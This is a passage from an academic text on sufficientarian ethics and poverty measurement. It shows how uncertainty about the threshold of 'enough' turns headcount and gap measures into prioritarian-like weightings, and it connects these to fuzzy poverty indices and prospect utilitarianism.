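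A similar problem arises with opinions about the moral threshold itself. Suppose it must be either 8 or 12, we start with a credence of 1/2 in each, and 60% of the people we ask say 8. Our new credence in 8 depends on how many people we asked and how reliable we think they are, as well as on the 60% share. If each person independently has a 60% chance of being right, each answer of 8 multiplies the odds in favour of 8 by 1.5, and each answer of 12 divides them by 1.5. With six answers of 8 and four of 12, the odds are 1.5² = 2.25, which is a credence of about 0.69. With sixty and forty, the odds are 1.5²⁰, or over 3,000 to 1. If people's answers have no connection with the truth, our credence should stay at 1/2 however many we ask. The calculations for ten and a hundred people assume independence, but real opinions are far from independent.

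### Choosing a threshold by vote

Basili and colleagues take the political approach and look for a voting rule that nobody can manipulate. In their model, a person's situation is a combination of levels on several dimensions, such as health and schooling, and several minimal combinations may be enough. If we score health and schooling from 0 to 4, for instance, a person might have enough with at least 3 on either dimension and at least 1 on the other. Each voter proposes a set of such minimal combinations. Basili and colleagues prove that simple majority rule gives nobody a reason to misreport her view if the number of voters is odd and no voter prefers a proposal to one that lies between it and her own favourite.

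With a single dimension, majority rule selects the median proposal. Suppose five voters propose thresholds of 6, 8, 10, 11 and 15, so the median is 10. The voter who proposed 15 cannot raise the median by proposing 40. She can change it only by proposing a number below 10, which would lower it. If the threshold were the average, which is also 10, she could raise it to 15 by proposing 40.

A vote like this gives officials one threshold that the people it applies to have had a say in. It does not tell them whether to count the people below the threshold or add up their shortfalls. Basili and colleagues define rankings of both kinds, and the vote is compatible with either. Preventing manipulation also does not make the result correct, since honest voters can all be wrong. A voter who thought that 15 was enough may accept 10 as the basis for policy and still have most of her credence in 15. The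 median also discards the spread of opinion, so these five voters produce the same threshold as they would if all had proposed 10.

### The shape of a credence distribution

If a person remains uncertain about the threshold instead of choosing one, the most useful quantity is her credence that someone at level w has enough. This is F(w), her credence that the threshold is at w or lower. The table gives F(w) at three levels for three distributions, each with a mean threshold of 10.

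| Credence over thresholds | F(7) | F(9) | F(11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak: 1/4 on 8, 1/2 on 10, 1/4 on 12 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Two peaks: 1/2 on 8, 1/2 on 12 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Evenly spread from 6 to 14 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

A single peak suits someone who has a best guess and thinks it could be moderately too high or too low. Two peaks suit someone who cannot decide between a demanding and an undemanding account and thinks the levels in between are unlikely because neither account supports them. Moving a person from 9 to 11 does not change her credence that the person has enough, even though the move crosses the average threshold. A second peak may also be an artefact of measurement. Xun and Lubrano found that converting the 15 national lines from 2005 to 2011 purchasing power parities produced a second peak.

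Someone with no idea where the threshold is could spread her credence evenly, but the result depends on the scale she uses. If she spreads it evenly over incomes from $1 to $4 a day, her credence that the threshold is below $2 is 1/3. If she spreads it evenly over the logarithm of income, because each doubling seems equally significant, that credence is 1/2. She also has to decide where the spread ends. If she sets an upper limit of 14, she is certain that everyone above 14 has enough, but if she leaves even a little credence for every higher level, she can't be certain that anyone does.

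## Averaging the headcount over possible thresholds

Someone who counts heads but does not know the threshold can still work out how many people she should expect to be below it. Since F(w) is her credence that a person at level w has enough, her credence that the person falls short is 1 − F(w). The expected headcount is the sum of these credences over everyone:

expected headcount = Σ [1 − F(wᵢ)].

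With credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in thresholds of 8, 10 and 12, Ana certainly falls short and Ben falls short with credence 3/4, so the expected headcount is 1 + 3/4 = 1.75. Averaging the headcounts at each threshold gives the same answer. Only Ana is short at 8, and both are short at 10 or 12, so the average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 2 = 1.75. The two methods agree even though the cases are linked (Ben cannot be short unless Ana is), because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

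Giving Ana the two units moves her from 7 to 9, past the possible threshold of 8, and lowers the expected headcount by 1/4. Giving them to Ben moves him from 9 to 11, past the possible threshold of 10, and lowers it by 1/2. So Ben should get the units, as he should when the threshold is certain to be 10, though the difference between the two options is smaller here.

This calculation assumes that one person falling below the correct threshold is equally bad whether that threshold is 8 or 12. A sufficientarian could reject this because she thinks that lacking enough is far worse if "enough" means subsistence than if it means contentment. We would then multiply the credence in each threshold by how bad it would be to fall below it if it were correct. If falling below 8 would be more than twice as bad as falling below 10, Ana gets the units. The rest of the argument assumes equal stakes, which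 is the natural default for someone who thinks that what matters is the number of people without enough.

### From a jump to a slope

When the threshold is uncertain, raising a person from w to w + d lowers the expected headcount by F(w + d) − F(w), the credence that the threshold lies between those two levels. If the credences in thresholds of 8, 10 and 12 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the single jump at a known threshold is replaced by three smaller jumps of those sizes. If the credence is spread continuously with density f, a small gain d at w is worth about f(w) × d, so the priority weight at w is f(w).

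Suppose the density rises linearly from zero at 6 to a peak of 1/4 at 10, and falls linearly to zero at 14. The priority weight is then 1/16 at Ana's level and 3/16 at Ben's. A tiny gain no longer makes a large difference at any level.

Averaging also weakens Shields's upward transfers objection. If a headcounter spreads her credence evenly over thresholds from 90 to 110, raising one person from 99 to 100 is worth 1/20 and raising another from 1 to 99 is worth 9/20, so she helps the person who is worse off. But the larger benefit counts only if it reaches the range of possible thresholds, so raising someone from 1 to 89 would still be worth nothing.

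### When the weight falls with well-being

Prioritarianism gives a benefit less weight the better off its recipient is, at every level of well-being. The averaged headcount does so only where the density of credence over thresholds is falling. If that density rises to a single peak and then falls, the weight increases with well-being up to the peak.

Subramanian (2004), in *Indicators of Inequality and Poverty*, discusses a general version of this condition for measures that average people's deprivation scores. Such a measure satisfies the transfer axiom if the score falls as income rises and is strictly convex in income, meaning that it falls more and more slowly. (If the convexity did not have to be strict, the ordinary gap would qualify.) In the averaged headcount, a person's score is 1 − F(w), which falls wherever the density is above zero and is strictly convex wherever the density is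 falling.

Below the peak, the averaged headcount can favour transfers from the worse off to the better off. With the density that peaks at 10, the credence that Ana has enough at 7 is 1/32, and the credence that Ben has enough at 9 is 9/32. If Ana gives Ben one unit, she drops to 6, where the credence is zero, and he rises to 10, where it is 16/32. The expected headcount falls by 6/32, so the transfer counts as an improvement. Above the peak, the averaged headcount favours transfers from the better off to the worse off. If a person at 13 gives one unit to a person at 11, both end up at 12, and the expected headcount falls by 2/32.

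This is a milder form of a familiar fault. Subramanian reports that distributing a fixed budget to minimise an FGT measure with α below 1 benefits only the richest of the poor. Someone who minimises the expected headcount has the same reason to concentrate help on people approaching the peak, but less and less reason to keep helping them once they pass it.

The shape of the threshold distribution can matter more than its mean, which is 10 in every row of the table. The last row uses the density e^(−t/10)/10, which is highest at zero and keeps falling as t increases.

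| Credence over thresholds | Expected headcount falls by, if Ana gets the units | If Ben gets the units |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 10 | 0 | 1 |
| One peak: 1/4 on 8, 1/2 on 10, 1/4 on 12 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Evenly spread from 6 to 14 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Two peaks: 1/2 on 8, 1/2 on 12 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Highest at zero and always falling | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The row with two peaks favours Ana because two units take her past 8 but would leave Ben between the two candidate thresholds, not because she is worse off. If we had one unit to give to either a person at 9 or a person at 11, the same credences would favour the person at 11, who would reach 12. When the two peaks are smooth, the priority weight rises to the lower peak, falls into the valley, rises to the upper peak and then falls from there on. For two people in the valley, the verdict is therefore prioritarian if both are below the level where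 the weight is lowest, and the reverse if both are above it.

Only the last row gives a prioritarian ranking. With that density, minimising the expected headcount is the same as maximising the sum of −e^(−w/10), which always rises with w, but by less and less. A headcounter's uncertainty can therefore produce full prioritarianism, but she would have to think that each possible threshold is less likely than the ones below it, all the way down to zero. Hardly any accounts of what counts as enough support that. If her best guess is subsistence, her density peaks there, and she gives little weight to small gains for people well below it. If she is certain that the threshold is not below some level, she gives no weight to gains that leave people under that level.

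### An even spread gives the gap

There is one distribution for which the averaged headcount turns into another standard measure. Suppose the credence is spread evenly from 0 to some highest possible threshold z. The part of this range above w has length z − w, so the credence that a person at w falls short is

(z − w)/z,

which is exactly her normalised gap from a threshold of z. Someone who only counts heads, but has no idea where between 0 and z the threshold lies, therefore ranks distributions in the same way as someone who is certain that it is z and adds up gaps.

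The threshold in the resulting gap measure is the highest one she considers possible, which is twice her average threshold. If her average is 10, she acts as if she measured gaps from 20. In the case of Ana and Ben, measuring gaps from 10 favours Ana. If gaps are measured from 20, both units would reduce either person's gap, so giving them to Ana is as good as giving them to Ben.

Averaging the headcount can also produce the squared gap. A person's score is ((z − w)/z)² if the threshold's probability density at w is 2(z − w)/z², which is highest at zero and falls linearly to zero at z. This density results from two independent standards of enough, each uniformly distributed from 0 to z, if a person counts as short only when she fails both. Here the priority weight does fall all the way up to z, but only because low thresholds are the most probable.

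### Fuzzy poverty measures

The nearest published versions of these formulas come from economists who treat poverty as a matter of degree. They borrow from fuzzy set theory, in which an object can belong to a set to a degree between 0 and 1. A membership function m(w) gives the degree to which a person at w belongs to the set of poor people, and the sum of everyone's degrees replaces the headcount.

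According to Qizilbash's *Philosophical Accounts of Vagueness, Fuzzy Poverty Measures and Multidimensionality*, Cerioli and Zani made the first attempt at a fuzzy poverty measure in 1990. In its simplest version, a person is definitely poor at or below one level of income and definitely not poor at or above a higher one. Between the two levels, the person's degree of membership in the set of poor people falls linearly from 1 to 0. If the levels are 6 and 14, Ana, at 7, has membership 7/8 and Ben, at 9, has membership 5/8. These are also our credences that each of them falls short if we spread our credence about the threshold evenly from 6 to 14.

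Cheli and Lemmi objected that the choice of the two levels was arbitrary, and in 1995 they proposed deriving membership from the distribution of income. Membership derived this way is a poor substitute for a credence because it depends on a person's position relative to others. Doubling everyone's income would leave it unchanged, but a sufficientarian who learned that everyone had become twice as well off would have no reason to double her estimate of what is enough.

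In *Semi-Heuristic Poverty Measures Used by Economists*, Villaverde, Albehery and colleagues give each person a degree of membership in the poor, which falls in a straight line from 1 at zero income to 0 at the poverty line z. The sum of these memberships, divided by the population, is the poverty gap (the FGT measure with α = 1), and the algebra is the same as for the even spread of credence. They choose a straight line mainly because it is the simplest function with the right end points. They then square each person's membership, the usual way to represent "very" in fuzzy logic, and get the squared gap as a count of people who are very poor.

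*Fuzzy Poverty Indices*, by Shorrocks and Subramanian, gives the most general result. Subramanian's survey cites it as work from 1994, but the *Journal of Income Distribution* published it only in January 2024. The paper starts from a family of conventional indices and replaces the division into poor and non-poor with a membership function. It shows that in certain circumstances a unique fuzzy index corresponds to the family and can be interpreted as the expected value of the conventional indices.

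This interpretation of the headcount is possible when m(w) goes from 1 to 0 as w rises, without ever increasing, because 1 − m(w) can then serve as F(w). The fall in membership between two levels is the probability that the poverty line lies between them. If membership rose anywhere, the probability for that stretch would be negative.

Shorrocks and Subramanian also find that the fuzzy indices keep the main properties of the conventional ones and may gain other desirable ones. The headcount, for example, can gain monotonicity, because a person's loss raises the expected headcount if there is any chance that the line lies between her old and new levels.

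To use a fuzzy measure, we need a reason to choose one membership function over another. Deffo Tassak, Fono and Sadefo Kamdem (2019), in *Fuzzy lower partial moment and Mean-risk Dominance*, list three sources of fuzziness that economists have studied: imprecise estimates of income, the many dimensions of poverty, and disagreement about where the poverty line is. Zheng (2015), in *Poverty: fuzzy measurement and crisp ordering*, uses the third to estimate the membership function directly instead of assuming its shape. According to Deffo Tassak and co-authors, he builds the function from a density and gives axioms for fuzzy measures that add up a separate contribution from each person.

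Suppose a quarter of the population puts the line at 8, half at 10 and a quarter at 12. Three quarters would then call Ben poor, so his membership is 3/4. Summing memberships gives the same result as averaging the headcounts from each person's line. The sufficientarian does this calculation too, even if these proportions are not her credences.

### Why a degree of membership is not a credence

On the degree theory of vagueness, which Qizilbash connects with fuzzy measures, Ben's 3/4 is the degree to which it is true that he is poor. Better evidence might change a credence of 3/4 to 0 or 1, but it need not change a degree of truth.

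Degrees of truth and credences also combine differently. In standard fuzzy logic, a conjunction is as true as its less true part. If "Ben is poor" is true to degree 3/4, then "Ben is not poor" and the contradiction "Ben is poor and Ben is not poor" are both true to degree 1/4. Nobody should have a credence of 1/4 in a contradiction. An expected headcount of 1.75 is an average of two possible answers, one person and two people, whereas on the fuzzy reading 1.75 is the actual size of the set of poor people. So the argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness applies directly only to the expected headcount.

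Qizilbash prefers a different interpretation, based on supervaluationism, the theory that a vague statement is definitely true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise. A fuzzy measure then reflects the range or proportion of admissible poverty lines on which a person is poor, which Qizilbash calls her vulnerability. This is closer to averaging over thresholds. But if we weight every admissible line equally, the weights may not match a person's credences, which might strongly favour some lines over others.

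He also warns against confusing fuzzy measures with measures of how deep someone's poverty is. To measure depth, we need a definite line to measure from. The two kinds of measure are easy to confuse when membership falls in a straight line from a level of zero, because membership then equals the normalised gap. They differ with Cerioli and Zani's straight line from 6 to 14. A person at 1 and a person at 5 both have a membership of 1, because both are definitely poor, but the first is much worse off.

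### Prospect utilitarianism

When the credence over thresholds has a single peak, the curve of F(w), the credence that a person has enough, is S-shaped. It rises more and more steeply up to the peak of the density and then levels off. The averaged headcount is then closely related to prospect utilitarianism, which Hun Chung proposed in 2017 as an alternative to sufficientarianism and which also uses an S-shaped curve.

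Chung takes the curve from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people respond to gains and losses relative to a reference point. Cato and Chung explain in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* (2025) that each person's reference point is the amount of resources at which she has enough. Each extra unit of resources adds more utility than the last below that point, and less above it. Losses also matter more than gains of the same size. Under prospect utilitarianism, we should maximise total utility.

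Chung's curve and the curve of the averaged headcount have similar shapes but different origins. Chung's describes how resources affect a person's utility, which he values in the ordinary utilitarian way. The curve of the averaged headcount describes how confident we are that a level of well-being is enough. If we became certain of the threshold, this curve would turn back into a jump, while Chung's would stay the same. Chung's curve also keeps rising at both ends, so even someone far below her threshold gains something from extra resources.

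Chung defines the threshold of prospect utilitarianism as what a person needs "to adequately function as a normal human being". Davies objects that prospect theory gives little support to this threshold. The objection doesn't affect the averaged headcount, which doesn't depend on any claim about the psychology of gains and losses.

Another of Davies's objections does apply to the averaged headcount. He imagines that we can help either Josiah, who is moderately far from adequate functioning and would come much closer to it, or Kate, who would otherwise die and would end up where Josiah is now. Prospect utilitarianism favours Josiah because he is nearer his threshold. Suppose that Josiah would go from 7 to 9 and Kate from 1 to 7, and that our credences that the threshold is 8, 10 or 12 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Helping Josiah lowers the expected headcount by 1/4, but saving Kate does not lower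 it at all, although she gains three times as much. This result is worse than that of Chung's prospect utilitarianism, which gives saving Kate at least some value.

Davies gives another example about length of life. Suppose that adequate functioning over a lifetime requires eighty years, and that we can give twenty more years either to a sixty-year-old or to a ten-year-old who cannot live past thirty. Prospect utilitarianism favours the sixty-year-old, who would reach the threshold. Uncertainty about the threshold would not help the child unless we gave some credence to a threshold as low as thirty. If we spread our credence evenly from 70 to 90 years, the sixty-year-old's extra years are worth 1/2 and the child's are worth nothing.

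The averaged headcount does better in lifeboat cases. Davies and Chung agree that a headcounter with a high threshold has no reason to save some passengers rather than let everyone die if even the survivors would not have enough. Suppose survivors would be at 7 and the dead at 0. A headcounter who is certain that the threshold is 10 is indifferent. If she has a credence of just 1/100 that it is 5, each life saved lowers the expected headcount by 1/100, so she saves as many people as she can. But this is a weak reason, and raising one person from 9 to 11 could outweigh saving dozens of lives.

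Chung also objects that sufficientarianism violates continuity, the requirement that a strict verdict survive sufficiently small changes. Davies replies that sufficientarians can reject continuity in welfare alone and accept it across everything that matters ethically, including goods such as autonomy. Cato and Chung respond with a proof that any view which counts the people above a fixed critical level is discontinuous, even if the level combines welfare with other goods. If the threshold is one of autonomy, for example, the discontinuity occurs at that level of autonomy.

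The averaged headcount avoids this result when credence is spread continuously over possible thresholds, because it no longer depends on one fixed level, but not when some exact level has positive credence. For example, if a sufficientarian has a credence of 1/2 that the threshold is exactly 10, moving someone from 9.99 to 10 still lowers the averaged headcount by half a person.

Cato and Chung defend continuity mainly because we cannot measure well-being precisely, so a small error should not overturn a verdict. But measurement error has a smoothing effect of its own. Deffo Tassak and his co-authors list imprecise income data as one source of fuzziness, and *Fuzzy chronic poverty* proposes a fuzzy approach to deal with measurement error. Suppose we know that the threshold is 10, but know only that Ben's level is equally likely to be anywhere from 7 to 11. The credence that he falls short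 is again 3/4. A better survey could settle this uncertainty about Ben's level, but not uncertainty about where the threshold lies.

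## Averaging the shortfall over possible thresholds

A sufficientarian who adds up gaps can deal with an unknown threshold by calculating each person's expected gap: the gap at each possible threshold, weighted by her credence in that threshold. Suppose a person at w gains a small amount d. If the threshold is at least w + d, the gain removes d units of shortfall. If the threshold is at w or lower, the person already had enough and the gain removes nothing. The threshold might also lie between w and w + d, but the credence in that shrinks to nothing as d does. The expected gap therefore falls by about d × P(T > w), and

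priority weight at w = P(T > w) = 1 − F(w).

A small benefit counts in proportion to the credence that its recipient does not yet have enough.

For a larger benefit, we add up the weights of the units gained. With credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in thresholds of 8, 10 and 12, the weight is 1 up to 8, 3/4 from 8 to 10, 1/4 from 10 to 12 and zero above 12. Ana's two units take her from 7 to 9, so the first counts for 1 and the second for 3/4, and her expected gap falls by 1.75. Ben's two units take him from 9 to 11 and count for 3/4 and 1/4, so his expected gap falls by 1. We get the same totals if we calculate the fall at each threshold, which is 1, 2 and 2 for Ana and 0, 1 and 2 for Ben, and weight these by the credences.

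Ana gets the units, as she does when the threshold is certain to be 10. Uncertainty makes more of a difference when only one unit is available. With a known threshold of 10, someone who adds up gaps is indifferent between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben. With the divided credence, giving it to Ana reduces the expected shortfall by 1, while giving it to Ben reduces it by 3/4, because Ben may already have enough and Ana certainly does not.

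When shortfall is measured by the squared gap, the weight is twice the expected gap, because (T − w)² falls at the rate 2(T − w) as w rises. Giving the two units to Ana reduces the expected squared gap by 8.25, compared with 2.5 if Ben gets them.

| Priority weight at | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, threshold certain to be 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap, credences 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 on 8, 10, 12 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
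| Squared gap, threshold certain to be 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared gap, same divided credence | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When Ana is at 7, the uncertainty has no effect on either measure. She is below every candidate threshold, so only the average threshold matters, and that is 10 in every row.

Averaging the shortfall gives a plausible verdict in Davies's case of Josiah and Kate, which was a problem for the averaged headcount. Saving Kate raises her from 1 to 7 and lowers the expected gap by 6, while helping Josiah from 7 to 9 lowers it by 1.75.

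### Transfers

The averaged headcount favours transfers to the worse off only where the density of credence is falling. The averaged gap does not need this condition, because the credence that the threshold lies above w can never rise as w rises, whatever the shape of the density.

We can check this one threshold at a time. Suppose a person at level b gives t units to a person at level a, where a + t is no higher than b − t.

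- If the threshold is at b or above, the recipient's gap shrinks by t and the giver's grows by t, so the total stays the same.
- If the threshold is at a or below, neither person has a gap before or after, and again nothing changes.
- If the threshold lies strictly between a and b, the recipient's gap shrinks by more than the giver's grows, because the giver had something to spare.

A Pigou–Dalton transfer never raises the expected gap across possible thresholds, and lowers it whenever we have some credence that the threshold lies between the two people's levels.

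Suppose Ben gives Ana one unit, so that both are at 8. If the threshold is certain to be 10, the total gap is 4 before and after. With the divided credence, the expected gap falls by 1/4, because the threshold might be 8, in which case Ben can spare the unit and Ana needs it. Someone who adds up gaps favours taking from people above the threshold to help people below it. When she is unsure where the threshold is, more transfers have some chance of doing this.

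She is still indifferent to a transfer between two people who are both below the lowest threshold she considers possible, or both above the highest. With three candidate thresholds, she is also indifferent to a transfer between people at 8.5 and 9.5. The standard definition of prioritarianism requires her to favour every Pigou–Dalton transfer, which she does only if she has some credence that the threshold lies in each stretch of the scale, however short. If her credence covers only part of the scale, it is a further question whether her ranking should be called prioritarian.

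### How averaging raises the exponent

A headcounter who spreads her credence evenly from 0 to z ranks distributions by their gaps from z. Someone who starts with gaps moves up in the same way. With the same even spread, the expected gap of a person at w is

(1/z) × ∫ (t − w) dt, taken from t = w to t = z, which equals (z − w)²/(2z).

This is z/2 times the square of the person's normalised gap from z. Since z/2 is the same for everyone, the evaluator ranks distributions as if she were certain that the threshold is z and added up squared gaps. If z is 20, helping Ana lowers the expected gap by (13² − 11²)/40 = 1.2 and helping Ben lowers it by (11² − 9²)/40 = 1. Someone who was certain that the threshold is 20 and added up unsquared gaps would find the two equally good.

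The same integral with (t − w)^α in place of t − w gives (z − w)^(α+1)/((α + 1)z), so averaging over thresholds spread evenly from zero raises the exponent by one. The exponent affects which conditions a poverty measure satisfies. A measure with α = 1/2 favours people just short of the threshold over people far below it, but the averaged version has an exponent of 3/2 and satisfies the transfer axiom.

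Averaging turns the squared gap into a cubed gap, which also satisfies transfer sensitivity. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, moving one unit from a person at 1 to a person at 3 adds 5.4 to the expected squared gap, while moving one unit from a person at 6 to a person at 8 adds only 3.9. The two transfers count equally when the threshold is known.

If the lowest possible threshold is above zero, the exponent rises only within the range of possible thresholds. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 6 to 14. The expected gap is then (14 − w)²/16 when w is between 6 and 14. Below 6 it is 10 − w, the ordinary gap from the average threshold, so people at 1 and 5 have the same priority.

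Economists know this relation from plotting measured poverty against the poverty line. Plotting the headcount gives the poverty incidence curve. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* explains that the area under the incidence curve gives the poverty deficit curve, which is closely linked to the gap, and that the area under the deficit curve gives the poverty severity curve, which is linked to the squared gap. With Ana at 7 and Ben at 9, the number of people below the line is 0 for lines up to 7, 1 for lines between 7 and 9, and 2 for lines above 9. The area under this headcount curve up to a line of 10 is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, the total gap at 10. The area under the resulting deficit curve up to the same line is 5, half the total squared gap. Dividing an area by the width it covers gives an average, so each of these steps amounts to averaging over lines with equal weights.

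A version of this step also works for uneven credences. Suppose the threshold T has any distribution with a finite average, and nobody's well-being is below zero. The expected gap at w is the area under P(T > t) from w upwards. Divided by the average threshold, it falls from 1 at w = 0 towards 0 as w rises, so we can read it as a headcounter's credence that a person at w falls short. Al Jedidi, Bouzaffour and Harthi (2016) study this operation on probability distributions, called the stationary excess operator, in *Refined properties for the Mellin transform, with applications to convergence of families*.

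In the running example, the headcounter who agrees with our gap-adder has a density over thresholds of 1/10 up to 8, 3/40 from 8 to 10 and 1/40 from 10 to 12. This density is P(T > w) divided by 10, so it never rises as w increases. Every averaged gap is therefore also the averaged headcount of someone who thinks low thresholds are at least as likely as high ones.

McNeil and Nešlehová (2009) prove a general result of this kind for normalised gaps in *Multivariate Archimedean copulas, d-monotone functions and ℓ1-norm symmetric distributions*, a study of how random quantities depend on one another. Any curve that we can get by averaging squared gaps over thresholds we can also get by averaging plain gaps, with different credences. The reverse is false, because the plain gap from a single known threshold has a weight that drops suddenly to zero, and no average of squared gaps has a sudden drop.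 We therefore cannot always tell from a person's verdicts whether she squares gaps or adds up plain gaps with more spread-out credences.

### From priority weights back to credences

An averaged gap always produces a priority weight that never rises. We can also go in the opposite direction, from a prioritarian's curve to a credence distribution. Let v be a value function that rises with w, by less and less, with a finite slope v′(0) at the bottom of the scale and a slope that falls to zero as w increases. Define

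F(w) = 1 − v′(w)/v′(0).

F is zero at the bottom. It never falls, because v′ never rises, and it approaches 1, because v′ approaches zero. So F has all the properties of a cumulative credence distribution over thresholds. (If v has a kink, v′ is the slope just to the right of it, and the drop in slope, divided by v′(0), is the credence that the threshold is exactly there.)

Someone who has these credences and adds up gaps gives well-being level w a priority weight of P(T > w) = v′(w)/v′(0). This is the prioritarian's weight divided by a constant, so this person and the prioritarian rank all distributions of well-being over the same people in the same way. The credences are unique, since only one F makes P(T > w) proportional to v′(w).

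Statisticians use a closely related fact. *Estimation of a k-monotone density, part 1* reports a 1956 theorem of Williamson's, which implies that any density that never rises is a mixture of uniform densities, each flat from zero to some point and zero beyond it. These have the same shape as the priority weight of someone who adds up gaps from a known threshold. A density that never rises and is also convex is a mixture of triangular densities, which have the same shape as the priority weight of someone who adds up squared gaps.

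The exponential curve is the easiest example. If v(w) = −e^(−w/10), the corresponding credence that the threshold is above w is e^(−w/10). This is the always-falling distribution that made the averaged headcount fully prioritarian. The priority weight falls from 1 at zero to about 0.50 at Ana's level and 0.41 at Ben's. With these credences, a person at w adds e^(−w/10) to the expected headcount, 10 times that to the expected gap and 200 times that to the expected squared gap. All three measures rank distributions in the same way because, if we learned that a person fell short, our expectations about how far would be the same whatever her level. A sufficientarian with these credences would therefore not need to choose a measure of shortfall.

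The value function may also grow without limit. With v(w) = ln(1 + w/10), the credence that the threshold is above w is 10/(10 + w), which is 1/2 at 10, 1/11 at 100 and 1/101 at 1,000. This falls so slowly that the average threshold is infinite, and so is everyone's expected gap. We can still compare distributions by what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls capped well-being, which is a person's well-being if she is below the threshold and the threshold itself otherwise. Capped well-being rises by as much as a benefit lowers her gap, and its expected value is finite for every w.

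### Curves that do not fit

The logarithm and the square root, two familiar prioritarian functions, fail the condition at the bottom of the scale. Their slopes, 1/w and 1/(2√w), grow without limit as w approaches zero. But a unit of well-being removes at most one unit of shortfall, whatever the threshold, so averaging over thresholds cannot give it a weight above 1. Both functions meet the condition if nobody can fall below some positive level. For people at 1 or above, the logarithm corresponds to a credence of 1/w that the threshold is above w, and the square root to a credence of 1/√w.

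Whatever happens near zero, the limit on the weight means that a small benefit to anyone can count for at most 1/P(T > b) times as much as the same benefit to a person at b. With the credences in our example, nobody can have more than 4/3 of the priority that Ben has at 9, however badly off she is. To count benefits to someone in extreme misery ten times as heavily as benefits to Ben, a gap-adder must be at least 90% confident that Ben already has enough. Many prioritarians would want to favour the person in misery by that much even when they are sure that Ben does not have enough. Averaging the plain gap does not allow this, although averaging the squared gap gives more priority to the very badly off.

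A slope that levels off above zero fails the other condition. Suppose the priority weight is 1/5 + (4/5)e^(−w/10), so that a benefit always counts for at least a fifth of what it would at zero well-being. The formula for F then approaches 4/5 instead of 1. We can assign the missing fifth of credence to a threshold that nobody reaches. On that hypothesis everyone falls short, so each unit of well-being removes a unit of shortfall and the ranking is utilitarian. A prioritarian whose weight never drops below some positive level therefore ranks distributions like a sufficientarian who has some credence that no amount is enough.

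### Dividing by the threshold

The results so far use absolute gaps. Dividing each gap by T doesn't change rankings when there is a single threshold, but it can when we average over several, because a unit of shortfall then counts for 1/8 if the threshold is 8 and 1/12 if it is 12. The priority weight at w becomes the sum, over all thresholds T above w, of the credence in T divided by T.

With thresholds as close together as 8, 10 and 12, this makes little difference. Ana's two units lower the expected normalised gap by about 0.173 and Ben's by 0.092, a ratio of 1.89 to 1 instead of 1.75 to 1. The effect is larger when very low thresholds are possible. Let the credence run evenly from 0 to z, and write x for w/z. The expected normalised gap is then

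If the threshold t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and z, a person whose level w is below z has an average proportional shortfall of (1/z) × ∫ (1 − w/t) dt, taken from t = w to t = z. This equals 1 − x + x ln x, where x = w/z.

The same expression appears as a statistical example in *Semiparametric bivariate extreme-value copulas* (Fernández Serrano, 2021). The expression's slope with respect to x is ln x, so the priority weight is proportional to ln(1/x), which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Someone at a hundredth of z has 6.6 times the priority of someone at half of z. With absolute gaps and the same credences, she has less than twice the priority. The extra priority comes from the lowest thresholds, where dividing by T turns a small gap into a large proportional shortfall. If no threshold below some positive level is possible, the weight stops growing once x falls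 to that level.

Normalising also changes which credences lead to which curves. An even spread of credence no longer gives the squared gap. The density must now rise in proportion to the threshold, so that the extra credence in high thresholds cancels the division by T. With absolute gaps, the exponential curve above required credences that were highest at zero. With normalised gaps, it comes from a density of te^(−t/10)/100, which follows from rescaling an example in McNeil and Nešlehová. This density is zero at a threshold of zero and has a single peak at 10, which is a much more natural opinion about how much is enough.

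Some curves with an infinite slope at the bottom now fit. Fernández Serrano shows that a curve from 1 at the bottom to 0 at the top is an average of normalised gaps if and only if it never rises and is convex. The curve 1 − √x passes this test, so we can represent a square-root value function that stops rising at z. This function corresponds to a credence of 1/2 that the threshold is exactly z, with the other half spread below z so that the credence in a threshold at or below w is √(w/z)/2 for any w below z. The logarithm still does not fit, because it has no finite value at zero.

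A sufficientarian can average either absolute or normalised gaps. Absolute gaps treat a unit of shortfall as equally bad on every hypothesis about the threshold, while normalised gaps treat zero well-being as equally bad on every hypothesis. Absolute gaps seem better suited to a scale on which only levels and differences are meaningful, since normalised gaps depend on where we put zero. If we add 100 to every level and every threshold, nobody's situation changes and the absolute gaps stay the same, but the ratio of Ana's benefit to Ben's on the normalised measure drops from 1.89 to 1.76.

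Economists normalise, dividing each gap by the poverty line, partly because they want measured poverty to stay the same when all incomes and the poverty line double. Absolute gaps would double too, but they would do so at every threshold, so a change of units cannot reverse a ranking. If the scale has a natural zero, someone might still think that having nothing is equally bad wherever the threshold lies, in which case she should normalise.

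### When priority also rises with depth

Crisp's formula applies a concave function g to well-being and stops counting at the threshold. If we average it over thresholds, keeping g fixed, a small benefit d to a person at w is worth g′(w) × d when the threshold is above w and nothing otherwise. The priority weight is therefore

g′(w) × P(T > w).

The first factor is the priority the sufficientarian would give to a person at w if she were sure that the person fell short, and the second is her credence that the person does fall short. With the logarithm and our usual credences, the weights at 7, 9, 11 and 13 are about 0.143, 0.083, 0.023 and 0. The first factor always falls as w rises, so the weight now falls even between candidate thresholds, where it was flat for the plain gap. A Pigou–Dalton transfer is therefore an improvement whenever the recipient starts below the highest possible threshold.

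This version also removes the limit on how much priority the very badly off can have. A sufficientarian can be certain that both Ana and someone at 0.7 fall short and still give a small benefit to the second person ten times the weight, because 1/0.7 is ten times 1/7. But the priority someone gives a person doesn't show how much of it comes from confidence that the person falls short and how much from the urgency of the shortfall. A sufficientarian who gives Ben three quarters of Ana's priority may be sure that he lacks enough but think his shortfall less urgent, or may think all shortfalls equally urgent but be unsure whether he has one.

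### Benbaji's several thresholds

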